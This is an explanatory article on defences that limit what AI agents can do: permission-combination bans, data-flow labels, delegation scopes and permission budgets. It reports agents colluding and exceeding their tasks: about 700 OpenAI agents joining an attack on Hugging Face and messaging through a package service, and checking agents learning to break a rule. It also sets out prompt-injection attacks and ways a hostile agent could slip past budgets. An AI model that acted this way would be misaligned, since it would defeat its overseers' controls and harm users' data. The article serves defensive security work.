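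Inserting the calls tests the enforcement point well because the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation. But a single inserted call is a simple attack, and a hostile model could plan over many steps and adjust when the enforcement point refused a call. Muruaga also tried 24 attack variants designed with full knowledge of the rules, and 23 failed. The other succeeded by splitting its actions between two sessions. The 0% results are therefore good evidence that the rules block the combinations they list, but not that the lists contain every dangerous combination. The rules also stopped the agents from completing some legitimate tasks.

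### What the agent has already read

A ban on a combination of permissions has to stay in force after the agent loses one of them, because what the agent has read stays in its context. If the ban covered only permissions held at the same time, the agent could read private code, lose that access and then publish what it had read.

Parkinson and colleagues prevent this by attaching lasting properties to the session. Once an agent has held permission to read sensitive data, the session counts as having sensitive data until it ends. Only the owner can start a new session, so the agent can't clear these properties by asking for one.

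A simulation of the coding assistant illustrates this. At minute 90, the assistant summarises the issues in repository D, one of which contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. Two minutes later, it starts reading private repositories. At minute 96, it tries to propose a change to D, which would make the code public, and the system blocks it. The system withdraws the assistant's access to the private repositories just after minute 110. When the assistant tries again at minute 125, it no longer has permission to read any private code, but the system still blocks the change because of what the assistant has already read in the session.

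An agent's permissions can change safely during a session if they change in the right order. Meta suggests that an agent could research on the internet first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This also works against a hostile model, as long as the agent has no private data during the research and never regains an outward channel in that session. The reverse order is unsafe because the agent could send what it learned from the internal systems over the internet.

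A rule that covers one session is easy to defeat if sessions can share information. One session could read a secret and save it to a file, and another could open the file and send it. Neither session's history would show the whole sequence. *Bounded Agents* allows this, and Muruaga lists it as a limitation. Agents in separate sandboxes may also be able to communicate through a shared service, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

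Starting a new session therefore helps only if nothing sensitive carries over. Many agents keep notes, and McKerchar warns that a malicious instruction saved in an agent's memory can return in every later session. A deployer could give sessions that handle private data their own storage and block any session that can send data out from opening it. If the sessions must share files, any session that opens a file must take on the properties of the session that wrote it.

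*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a system should clear an agent's context and its security record together. Suppose a search returns an instruction to grant location access at the next request. If the system clears only the record, it cannot trace the next action to the search. If it keeps both, it may link an old search to a later, unrelated request, such as one for a photo, and wrongly flag an attack.

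The SEAgent system clears both after each user request. It stores past requests and tool results separately and records where each came from. When a new request needs an earlier result, the system restores that result and its origin together.

### Following the data

SEAgent uses information-flow tracking, which labels data and follows the labels as the data moves. A rule about action types blocks the coding assistant from commenting on an issue in D after reading the public code in A, because the assistant is sending something after reading something. Information-flow tracking can allow the comment because A's code is public, and can still block it if the assistant has read one of the private repositories.

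SEAgent records these movements as a graph. The user, the agents, their tools and any databases are points, and each transfer of information adds an arrow. Labels describe whether a tool reads or changes things, how sensitive its operation is, whether its data is personal and whether its source is trustworthy. Before a tool runs, the system looks for paths that match a forbidden pattern. One rule blocks any path from highly sensitive personal data to the tool that sends email.

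In tests on AgentDojo, prompt injections succeeded against an unprotected agent 39.14% of the time, and never against SEAgent. But Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its authority only when malicious input prompts it to, so the result doesn't extend to a hostile model. The rule about email and personal data would still work against such a model, because it applies even without untrusted input, but the rule against letting untrusted web content trigger sensitive actions would not stop a model that took those actions on its own.

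SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule. If an untrusted agent can send personal data through a tool other than email, the email rule doesn't help. It would be safer to list the places where sensitive data may go and refuse everything else.

Incorrect labels are another weakness. SEAgent blocked two legitimate tasks because it treated Wikipedia as an untrusted source. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use, but anyone can edit most of its pages, so an attacker could place an instruction there.

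CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, uses two models. One plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, and the other processes outside text but can't call tools. An instruction on a web page can't change the plan because the planning model never receives the page. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes this design as separating control flow (the choice of actions) from data flow (the information those actions use).

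Outside text can still supply a harmful detail. Ji and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who asks an agent to let a relative in, using an ID number from a recent message. Anyone able to alter that message could insert their own number, and the agent would follow the intended plan but let in the wrong person. The separation also depends on the planning model being trustworthy. If that model is hostile, it can write a harmful plan without reading anything malicious. Protection then depends on the rules that CaMeL's software applies to each action. When McKerchar wrote, no mainstream agent software had adopted the design.

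Jiang and colleagues' system, ChainCaps, comes closest to the stricter rule for a hostile model. It gives each piece of data a list of places it may go. When the agent combines data, the result may go only to places that every piece allows, and summarising or rewriting the data can't add a destination. For example, if salary data may appear only on the user's screen and public news may go anywhere, a summary of both may appear only on the screen.

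In tests with five models on 56 attack tasks, ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%. Most of the remaining failures involved scripts or commands that moved data where ChainCaps couldn't track it. The results also depended heavily on the quality of the tool descriptions. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack with expert descriptions but only 27.3% with naive ones.

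A language model makes this tracking much less precise, because any part of its context could affect any part of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that, for now, the output has to carry every label found in the input. After enough steps, everything has every label, a problem known as label explosion. Jiang and colleagues accept much of this imprecision. Once restricted data enters the model's context, ChainCaps applies the same restrictions to everything the model later writes in that session.

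This caution is necessary because a hostile model could put a secret into any text it writes, so the system can't safely trust its claim that a paragraph uses only public sources. Within a single context, information-flow tracking therefore gives much the same result as lasting session properties. It is more precise when separate contexts handle different data, or when ordinary software moves a file without showing it to the model.

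Information-flow tracking also misses combinations in which no data needs to move, such as deleting a database and then its backups. Muruaga compared prohibiting combinations with a simplified version of SEAgent's tracking. InjecAgent's data-stealing attacks succeeded 0% of the time against prohibited combinations and 1.7% against tracking. The disruptive attacks in Agent Security Bench succeeded 0% of the time against prohibited combinations and 60% against tracking. The simplified version leaves out parts of SEAgent, so these results may understate how well SEAgent works. A deployer could use tracking to prevent leaks and also prohibit combinations of actions that are destructive together.

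Some legitimate work requires sharing private data. For example, a programmer may want to move a function from a private repository to a public one. Parkinson and colleagues would require either that the owner approve that particular use or that a trusted process prepare a safe copy for a separate session. ChainCaps similarly accepts a single-use approval tied to one request and the data behind it. The approval should cover the exact text and destination, because permission to publish "the function" would let an untrusted agent choose what else to include.

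## Passing permissions to other agents

An agent often splits a large task among other agents and gives them permissions to do their parts. The programmer might ask the coding assistant to summarise the issues in repository D and repair the failing build in A, and the assistant might start a new agent for each job. Limiting each agent may then fail to limit the whole task, because several agents can stay within their own limits and together cause a large loss.

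### How authority narrows

In a typical delegation, a person authorises an agent, which writes instructions for a new agent and asks the system to give the new agent some of its own permissions. The new agent does its task, reports back, and may delegate further. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that context can be lost at each step. The delegating agent may pass on only part of the person's request, and the new agent may call a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the person it works for.

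*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets a rule that an agent may pass on only the resources a subtask needs, never its full authority. *Authorization Architectures* describes this kind of narrowing as an intuition common to a few early proposals, not a settled consensus.

*Bounded Agents* gives an exact version of the rule. An agent's scope consists of the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it must avoid (X). When the agent delegates, the system combines its scope with the scope that the new agent's role allows:

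(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, but it must obey the prohibitions from either one. For example, the assistant might delegate the repair of the build:

| | Coding assistant | Repair role | Repair agent's scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | A, D and the private repositories | A and the build server | A |
| Actions | Read, write, comment | Read, write, comment, delete | Read, write, comment |
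| Data | Public and private | Public | Public |
| Prohibited pairs | Write and comment | Write and delete | Both pairs |

The repair agent can't use the build server, because the assistant had no access to it. The repair agent also can't both write code and comment in the same session, although its role would allow this. Software outside the model determines the repair agent's permissions, so a hostile assistant can't pass on permissions it doesn't have.

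A hostile assistant can still pass on information by copying private code into the repair agent's instructions. The repair agent could then post the code in a comment without having permission to read it. *Bounded Agents* therefore has the record of past actions passed along with each delegation, so a ban on reading and then posting applies to the two agents together.

The credentials have to enforce the narrowing too. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer, which avoids a request to a central server at every delegation. In *AgentCap* (2026), each delegating agent signs the token it passes on. When the last agent in the chain makes a request, the system checks that every link back to the original grant has a valid signature, is no broader than the one before, and has not been revoked.

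These checks can't establish whether the original scope was sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that cryptography can stop later agents from expanding a scope, but that a model may have chosen the original scope.

Agents can also create resources that nobody listed at the start. In *L3M* (2026), a system whose agents can start other agents, a new agent gets access to its parent's own code branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't include. Descendants can therefore have access beyond the original grant, so the paper's proof has to extend the limit to cover each ancestor's branches and mail.

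### Why reach cannot grow along a chain

Muruaga proves that the resources within an agent's reach can't increase from one agent in a chain to the next. Each agent has a ceiling and a running total of what the chain has already used. A resource r is within reach if it is in the agent's scope and its score, blast(r), fits into what remains:

blast(r) ≤ ceiling − amount used

The proof compares an agent with its parent. Every resource on the agent's list is also on its parent's, because the system kept only resources on both lists. The agent's ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and its running total starts at its parent's total, so it can use no more than its parent has left. The agent can therefore reach only resources that its parent can also reach. The same argument applies to each further delegation.

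The proof depends on the running total. Suppose the parent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.8. If its child started from zero with a ceiling of 0.7, the child could reach a resource with a score of 0.40, which the parent could no longer reach.

The theorem allows an agent's reach to stay the same, but Muruaga suggests multiplying the ceiling by 0.7 at each hop so that it shrinks. Starting from 1.0, with nothing yet used, the five resources that *Bounded Agents* scores as examples drop out as follows:

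| Position in the chain | Ceiling | Resources within reach |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1.0 | Calendar entry (0.14), team document (0.40), customer record (0.72), external email (0.78), production database (0.88) |
| After one hop | 0.70 | Calendar entry, team document |
| After two hops | 0.49 | Calendar entry, team document |
| After three hops | 0.343 | Calendar entry |

The calendar entry becomes unreachable after six hops, when the ceiling is about 0.12. Earlier use makes resources unreachable sooner. If the first agent uses 0.40 on the team document before it delegates, the next agent has only 0.30 left and can't reach that document.

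Muruaga tested the software on 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hops, and every one gave the expected result. This shows that the code follows the model, but not that 0.7 is a good factor. The factor doesn't depend on the task, so an agent whose only job is to email customers couldn't send anything after a single hop. A company might then leave the emails to the first agent, which can also reach the production database. Setting each ceiling according to the subtask would be safer.

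### Several agents under one parent

The theorem covers a single line from parent to child, so it doesn't limit what several children of the same parent can do in total. If the first agent starts three agents with ceilings of 0.70 each and the system counts their use separately, they can use 2.1 between them, more than twice the original ceiling. An agent with a $10,000 budget could likewise give $10,000 to each of five others. None would have more than their parent, but together they could spend $50,000.

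*Agent Contracts* (2026) prevents this by requiring the children's budgets to add up to no more than the parent's. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) also counts what the parent spends itself:

parent's own spending + sum of children's budgets ≤ parent's budget

If every agent obeys this rule, total spending can't exceed the budget at the top. Suppose the coding assistant has $10,000, spends $1,000 and gives two agents $4,000 and $5,000. The agent with $5,000 might spend $2,000 and pass on $3,000, but it and the agents below it still spend at most $5,000 in total. Adding the other agent's $4,000 and the assistant's own $1,000 gives at most $10,000. Software can check the planned budgets before any agent starts work.

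Enforcing those budgets is harder than allocating them. *Agent Contracts* tested a team of three agents on 50 research topics, and the agents' allocations never added up to more than the total budget. But one agent used 56,000 units of text on a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor could measure each model call only after it had finished. Such an overrun does little harm when the budget is for text but could be disastrous when it is for payments, so an enforcement point should check the largest possible charge against the remaining budget before allowing the action.

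Lost messages can also cause agents to exceed a budget that was correct at the start. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers an authorisation for two payments, one by each of agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends one too, but the reply gets lost, so the system treats A's payment as failed and gives A's allowance to B. B pays again, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments in total.

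A slow payment and a failed one look the same until a reply arrives, so waiting longer doesn't solve this. Zhu and Wang's system keeps the allowance reserved until the receiving service proves either that the payment happened or that it didn't and no longer can. Some of the budget may stay locked forever, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a firm spending limit.

All the agents working on a task also need to share one limit. *FactGate* (2026), a system that limits how much data agents can extract, records extraction by every descendant agent on the original task's ledger. Another task started by the same person gets its own ledger, so the limit doesn't cover the two tasks together. *FactGate* requires a person to approve every grant. Without that approval, an agent that could start new tasks could give itself any number of extraction budgets.

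Money budgets can simply be added together, but the losses from combined permissions can't, even if the permissions are split between agents that can communicate.

### The influence graph

Christophe Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, from July 2026, uses a graph to find agents that could affect one another. Each agent is a point. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read or the two can exchange messages, and if their permissions are far enough apart in the organisation for the connection to matter.

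Messaging can carry influence in both directions, even if one agent only gives orders and the other only carries them out. A reply can contain a malicious instruction, so an agent at the bottom of a chain may be able to direct its parent. Muruaga's theorem limits what that agent can do with its own permissions, but the agent's effective authority may be greater.

Parisel measures distance on a tree of the organisation, with the whole company at depth 0, its main divisions at depth 1, and so on. For two different resources, let k be the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. The distance between them is

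d = F × 2^−(2k+1)

F ranges from 1 to 2 and reflects the more sensitive of the two resources. Each extra level of depth divides the rest of the formula by four. Two permissions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

In Parisel's example, the company consists of Operations and Corporate. Operations contains Finance and Engineering, and Corporate contains Legal. The smallest unit containing both a Finance resource and an Engineering resource is Operations, so k = 1. With F = 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. The only unit containing both Finance and Legal is the whole company, so k = 0 and the distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875.

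The example draws an arrow only if the distance is at least 0.21875. It also sets a separate limit of 0.5 on the distance between any two permissions that an agent holds itself or could reach by influencing others. Two agents using resources from the example can each be well under that limit and exceed it together:

| Agent | Permissions | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Finance agent | Write wire transfers; write the rate feed | 0.055 |
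| Legal agent | Read legal holds; read the corporate audit package | 0.014 |
| Both, if they can exchange messages | All four | 0.875 |

If the company lets the two agents message each other, arrows run both ways between them. Each agent's total then includes the other's permissions, and both totals exceed the limit of 0.5. Closing the channel would bring both totals back under the limit, as long as the agents had no other connection.

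A limit on distance misses some arrangements that are dangerous for other reasons. In another of Parisel's cases, one agent needs approval to access a release and also writes the evidence that the approving agent reads. Their permissions span only 0.21875, so both pass the distance limit. Parisel adds a separate test that flags pairs in which an agent can influence whoever controls its access, including this one.

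### What an arrow means

An arrow on the graph shows that influence is possible, not that an attack has happened or would work. The receiving agent might ignore what it reads. Influence also may not carry through a path of several agents. For example, one agent might be able to change a second agent's calendar, and the second might write reports for a third, without the calendar affecting the reports. The graph also leaves out timing and conditional approvals, which could block a path. Parisel presents the graph as a way to find arrangements that need review.

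A missing arrow does not prove safety either. In the example, a real connection between two agents gets no arrow because its distance, 0.014, is below the threshold. For untrusted agents, a deployer could set the threshold to zero so that every known connection counts. This would still miss connections that nobody had thought of, such as the package service that OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages.

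The distance also doesn't measure loss. Reading a database and deleting it are at distance zero because they involve the same resource. The graph is better used to identify groups of agents that could act together. The deployer can then calculate L(S) for each group as if one agent held all the group's permissions. If the Finance and Legal agents have permission sets S₁ and S₂, the deployer would compare L(S₁ ∪ S₂) with the cap.

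### Copies of the same model

*Bounded Agents* normally assumes that an adversary controls only one participant in the chain. If the adversary controls several, the chain theorem still holds because it depends only on permissions. The rules on combinations still work too, but only within each session.

It makes sense to assume that only one participant is compromised when the participants are very different, because an attacker has to find a separate weakness in each. Copies of one model may share both weaknesses and aims, so Google DeepMind plans on the assumption that all untrusted copies are working together.

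Copies of the same model tend to fail together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which either failed. If each copy fails in 10% of tasks, that overlap means both fail in about 9.5%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. A second copy that checks the first copy's work therefore adds much less protection than it seems to.

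Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the overlap significantly. Choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference.

Shared failures also weaken approval rules. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegations that take effect only if several parties authorise them, such as two out of three. If the three approvers are copies of one model, an argument that persuades one may well persuade the others.

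The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is better evidence of deliberate cooperation among agents than the study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, which measured errors. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra, who investigated the incident for the AI evaluator METR, report that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the shared message board took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some had earlier put their own tasks at risk by running experiments for the group.

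The agents also delegated work without a permission system. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. A signed chain of tokens would not have recorded these assignments, because the agents passed on requests rather than permissions. According to *PROVE* (2026), OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals among the causes of the incident.

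*PROVE* also describes how two agents can start breaking a rule together without an attacker's involvement. The agents check each other's work over ten rounds and may accept it only after reading a complete log. The log is too long to send, so the rule always requires them to reject the work. After repeated rejections, both learn to accept it anyway.

Using a different model for the checking agent is worthwhile because it reduces shared mistakes, but it doesn't rule out cooperation. About 95% of the agents in the OpenAI incident were copies of one internal model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. When calculating the worst case, a deployer should therefore group agents by whether they can communicate, regardless of model.

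## Budgets on the authority an agent holds

A coding assistant that repairs a build may need to write code for six minutes and only read for the rest of the day. A deployer who fixes the assistant's permissions in advance has to let it write all day or have someone approve each change. A permission budget, which caps total authority or total possible loss over a period, can avoid this choice. An agent uses more of an authority budget when it holds more powerful permissions or holds them for longer.

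### Risk tokens for people

The idea is older than AI agents. *MarketNet*, a design from 2000, used prices and budgets for network resources to limit what an attacker could do. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) reports that JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, proposed something similar for government secrets. The government would decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing each year, then share information until the risk reached that level. The panel thought that trying to minimise risk was a mistake, because every operation carries some. It also found that people were avoiding the existing rules. In Iraq, for example, troops treated images from Predator drones as unclassified and protected them with improvised precautions.

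JASON suggested measuring risk in tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day, and riskier access would require more tokens. According to The Washington Times (2004), the panel considered letting someone view a document once on a screen less risky than giving the same person a paper copy.

*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) applied the idea to systems that compare a document's classification with a reader's clearance. Its system estimates the risk of each request as the probability of damage times the value of that damage. It allows any request below a soft boundary and refuses any above a hard one. For a request in between, it deducts the excess over the soft boundary from the user's line of risk credit. If, for illustration, the boundaries were 10 and 50, a request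 with a risk of 30 would use 20 of that credit. The credit lines cap the risk that staff can take above the soft boundary, but requests below it use no credit, so a disloyal employee could make any number of them.

Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, proposed letting employees buy and sell tokens, so that the tokens would go to whoever expected the most benefit from a risky request. They argue that a fixed supply of tokens limits the damage even if the risk estimates are wrong. But it limits only the damage as measured in tokens, so if a document requires a tenth of the tokens it should, the same supply allows ten times the planned damage.

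*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) proposes charging users for every access, including those their jobs already allow. In one example, a hospital intern gets 200 units a week. A task outside the intern's role costs five times the normal price, 35 units instead of 7, so the intern can do it in an emergency but not routinely. The price is infinite if the task would give one person two roles that the hospital wants to keep separate.

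Salim and colleagues cite a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which staff made 17% of all record accesses through an override meant for exceptions, which was too many for anyone to audit. A budget would let staff keep the override while limiting how many records each person could access.

### What changes with software agents

These schemes would have demanded a lot of both staff and administrators. Each time a nurse wanted to open a record, she would have to consider what else she might need her budget for later in the week. Salim and colleagues worried that some staff would save their budget and avoid records they needed, while others would rush to spend their units before they expired. Administrators would have to price every task and predict how often each person would perform it. Hiding the prices and budgets would spare staff these decisions, but then the prices couldn't influence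 what they chose. Salim and colleagues had not tested any of this on real users, and Molloy and colleagues relied on simulations.

Parkinson and colleagues argue that much of the burden disappears when the user is software. An agent can compare prices before every action without getting tired. Its budget can refill every minute, which removes the reason for a spending spree, and its prices can be based on the classes of operation that platforms already define.

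In an older scheme, Salim and colleagues expected employees to conserve their budgets because running out early could lead to an audit. An agent has no reason to fear an audit, so software outside the model has to enforce the budget.

### Baseline, envelope and ceiling

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a system for agents called elastic least privilege. An agent starts with little authority, borrows more when a task needs it, and loses the extra authority automatically. A credential issuer, which is a program outside the model, rules on each request and supplies short-lived credentials. It applies these limits:

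| Limit | What it means | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Authority the agent always holds, at no cost | Read issues in A and D |
| Envelope | The most the agent can have unless its owner changes the policy | Also read and write code in all 50 repositories, and propose changes |
| Ceiling | What the agent may never do or combine, at any price | Delete repositories, change their administration, or combine untrusted input, sensitive data and an outward channel |

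The agent's owner sets the envelope, and the organisation's security staff set the ceiling. The ban on the combination in the last row comes from the Rule of Two and applies to the session's lasting properties. The issuer checks the ceiling before it calculates how much of the budget a request would use, so even an agent with a large budget can't get an exception to the ceiling.

The agent borrows each permission on a lease of at most 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight. With illustrative weights of 1 for reading and 3 for writing, the agent can borrow a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20. It can return a permission early to save money. The issuer withdraws each permission when its lease ends, and withdraws all borrowed permissions if the budget reaches zero.

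### How the price rises

The agent pays for each minute that it holds borrowed permissions:

cost per minute = 1/(1 − proximity) × the sum of (weight × surcharge)

Proximity is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. If there are several forbidden combinations, the issuer uses the one with the highest share. For the ban on combining untrusted input, sensitive data and an outward channel, the multiplier works out as follows:

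| Properties the session has | Proximity | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | None, because the issuer refuses the request |

The coding assistant can always read public issues, so its sessions start with untrusted input and a multiplier of 1.5. Reading the code in A has a weight of 1, so it uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to A has a weight of 3 and adds an outward channel, which raises the multiplier to 3. Reading and writing together therefore use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

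The multiplier applies to every permission the agent has borrowed. Once the assistant can write to A, the read permission alone uses 3 units of the budget a minute instead of 1.5. The rate depends on the permissions held and the session's properties, so an agent can't lower it by acquiring a dangerous set of permissions in small steps.

Small steps actually cost more because of a surcharge for repeated requests. In the example, it is

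surcharge = 1 + 0.25 × the sum of 2^(−m/30) over all earlier requests

where m is the number of minutes since each request. A request made a moment ago adds 0.25, one from 30 minutes ago adds 0.125, and one from an hour ago adds about 0.06. Refused requests count too. The issuer fixes the surcharge on a permission when it grants it.

The example budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. Before granting a request, the issuer checks that the budget could cover the new total rate for ten minutes. If it couldn't, the request goes to the owner, who can approve a top-up that the agent may use only for the approved permissions. Parkinson and colleagues chose these figures to make the system's behaviour easy to see.

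### A repair and an attack

The paper's worked example comes from a short simulation in which the assistant's actions follow a script. It illustrates the formulas and is not an experiment on how real agents behave.

In one task, the programmer asks the assistant to repair the failing build in A. The assistant borrows read access at minute 40 and spends six minutes finding the fault, which uses 9 units. It then requests write access. The surcharge on this second request is about 1.22, which brings the total rate to 14 units a minute. Six minutes later, it saves the repair and returns both permissions. The whole task uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

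The other task is the attack in which an issue in D contains instructions for the assistant to publish the user's private code. The ceiling blocks the leak, while the budget limits how many private repositories the assistant can have access to at once.

From minute 92, the assistant asks for access to one private repository a minute. The session now has untrusted input and sensitive data, so the multiplier is 3. The surcharge rises from 1.16 on the first repository to 2.97 on the eighth, and the total rate rises from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3. When the assistant asks for a ninth at minute 100, about 450 units remain in the budget under the formulas. Ten minutes at the rate with the ninth included would use about 590, so the issuer refers the request to the owner.

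The issuer adds the next 21 requests to the same referral, so the owner sees one request for 22 private repositories during a task that only involves summarising issues. That should look more suspicious than 22 separate prompts. The budget runs out just after minute 110, and the issuer withdraws all eight repositories, each of which the assistant has held for between 11 and 18 minutes.

Without the surcharge, the same rules would have let the assistant hold access to 13 repositories before the issuer referred a request to the owner.

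### Showing the agent its prices

The issuer also tells the agent how much of its budget each available tool would use and how much its unused permissions are taking up. When the issuer refuses a request, it gives the reason and any alternative that would use less of the budget. Parkinson and colleagues hope that agents will then choose less powerful tools and return permissions sooner, as the assistant does in the repair.

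Nobody has yet tested this. An agent might ignore the prices or save so much of its budget that it fails to finish its work. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents that see no prices, agents told only to prefer low privilege, agents that see prices but have no enforced budget, and agents that see prices and have an enforced budget. The comparison would show whether seeing prices changes agents' choices even without an enforced budget.

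The deployer should assume that an untrusted agent ignores how much of its budget each permission uses, since an adversary has no reason to conserve its budget except to get more access later. The issuer's limits hold whether or not the agent pays attention to its budget.

Visible prices can help an attacker find sensitive data. At the start of a session, for example, reading a private repository costs twice as much as reading A. Salim and colleagues noticed a similar problem in hospitals, where a high price on a famous patient's record might make staff curious. Showing only broad price bands would reveal less to an attacker, but it would also give an honest agent less information.

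### The bound on authority held over time

The budget guarantees a limit on the total weight of the borrowed permissions multiplied by how long the agent holds them. Over any period,

weight × minutes held ≤ budget at the start + refill rate × minutes + top-ups

If the weight changes during the period, the left side adds up each stretch separately.

The proof starts from the fact that the multiplier and the surcharge are never below 1, so each minute uses at least as many units as the total weight of the borrowed permissions. The budget can't go below zero, so the agent can't use more units than it had at the start plus any it received.

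With a full budget of 600 units, a refill of 5 units a minute and no top-ups, the bound for one hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900. By weight alone, this would allow 15 read permissions or five write permissions for the whole hour. The multiplier usually lowers the real limit. With a multiplier of 3, as in the attack, 900 units cover at most five read permissions for the hour.

The 600-unit budget matters most for short bursts of activity. Over a full day the bound is 7,800 units, of which 7,200 come from the refill. A patient adversary can therefore accumulate a lot of exposure, and a deployer worried about months of slow misuse should focus more on the refill rate than on the size of the budget.

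Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the same bound holds for any metered budget, and they describe their bound as a restatement of the one in Salim and colleagues' model. The multiplier, the surcharge and the visible prices affect what an agent can get for its units, but they add no guarantee.

### Exposure and harm

An agent can do serious harm with very little exposure. At the start of the attack, borrowing one private repository for five seconds uses about 0.3 units, and five seconds may be enough to copy a password. Writing malicious code to A could be just as quick.

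The limit of eight repositories also depends on the scripted assistant keeping access to each one after reading it. A hostile agent could return access as soon as it had copied the contents. If that took five seconds per repository, the example's rules would let it read all 48 private repositories in four minutes, using about 80 units. The ceiling would still stop it from publishing them through any route the issuer controls, but the budget would do almost nothing to limit what it read.

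A deployer could improve this by setting a minimum charge. If every loan used at least ten minutes' worth of units, the same agent would have to stop after nine repositories. Charging for each record, as Salim and colleagues do, would suit secrets even better, because the damage depends on what the agent reads and hardly at all on how long it keeps the permission.

Parkinson and colleagues say that their bound limits exposure rather than harm. If misuse of an authority can't be undone, they recommend putting that authority under the ceiling or requiring approval each time the agent uses it. For the coding assistant, this could mean having a person approve every change to A before others can install it.

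When calculating L(S), a deployer should therefore include everything the agent could borrow during a session, even if it could never hold it all at once. For the coding assistant, that means private code from all 48 repositories. The budget lowers the worst-case loss only where damage takes time or increases with the amount of access. For example, the billing agent can send 200 messages an hour, so a 20-minute lease that it couldn't renew would limit it to about 67 fraudulent messages.

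The budget doesn't limit the agent's baseline authority, because the agent holds it permanently and it doesn't count against the budget. The worst-case loss from the baseline has to be acceptable by itself.

### Delays in withdrawing access

An agent may be able to use a permission for a while after the issuer withdraws it, because a service may have stored its earlier decision to accept a token, and requests already under way normally finish. The agent can therefore exceed the bound by the weight it holds multiplied by the length of the delay.

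If the issuer withdraws eight read permissions and the change takes two minutes to reach GitHub, the excess is 16. That is very little compared with a bound of 900, but two minutes could be enough time to copy the contents of eight repositories.

The delay could be much longer with ordinary tokens. GitHub's app tokens last for an hour, while the longest write lease in the example is 20 minutes, so a token could keep working for 40 minutes after the lease ends unless someone cancels it. Parkinson and colleagues suggest checking for cancellation while the token is in use or sending requests through a proxy. If the proxy keeps the token and checks the lease before each request, the agent never holds a token it could use after the lease ends. A deployer would have to measure the remaining delay in a working version of the system and use the longest delay in the worst-case estimate, since an adversary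 can choose when to act.

### Draining the budget on purpose

An adversary can also use up the budget to block legitimate work. Any agents that the coding assistant starts share its budget, so it can't get more by creating helpers, but one compromised helper can use up everything the others need.

The surcharge makes the disruption last longer. Suppose the programmer asks for another build repair at minute 130, about 20 minutes after the attack emptied the budget. If requests waiting for the owner count towards the surcharge, the surcharge would be nearly 6. Reading and writing in A would then use about 70 units a minute, and the issuer would require 700 units before granting the request, more than the 600 the budget can hold. The programmer would have to approve a top-up or wait until about minute 175.

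Parkinson and colleagues regard this as an attack on availability, not a failure of safety, and point out that an empty budget during an unrelated task is a useful warning. That is reasonable if the owner investigates, but an owner in a hurry may approve a top-up instead, and every top-up raises the bound. Someone who has to do this often may ask for a larger budget.

The owner's decision is therefore an obvious target for an adversary, especially since users tend to approve permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues want the issuer to write the explanation the owner sees from its own records of the task, the requested permissions and the session, because the agent's account could come from an injected instruction. The ceiling still applies even if the owner approves everything.

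### The four assumptions

The guarantees hold only if every action the agent can take goes through the issuer. Any stray password or token gives the agent authority that has no lease and does not count against its budget.

The baseline must also stay within the ceiling, because the issuer checks only requests for additional authority. An assistant whose baseline let it read public issues, read private code and post comments could leak the code without requesting more.

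This needs checking again whenever the baseline changes. Under the proposal, the system suggests that the owner add a permission to the baseline if the agent has borrowed it in enough of its recent tasks, and remove permissions the agent has stopped using. Parkinson and colleagues warn that frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission, not that it is safe for the agent to hold it permanently. A hostile agent could borrow a permission regularly to make it look routine, and if the owner then added it to the baseline, the agent would have it without a lease or a charge.

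Another assumption is that the deployer labels each permission correctly. A wrong label can let a forbidden combination of permissions through, as it did in the Agent Security Bench tests. Parkinson and colleagues suggest having a language model propose labels and ordinary software check them against the tool's declared permissions and, where possible, its source code.

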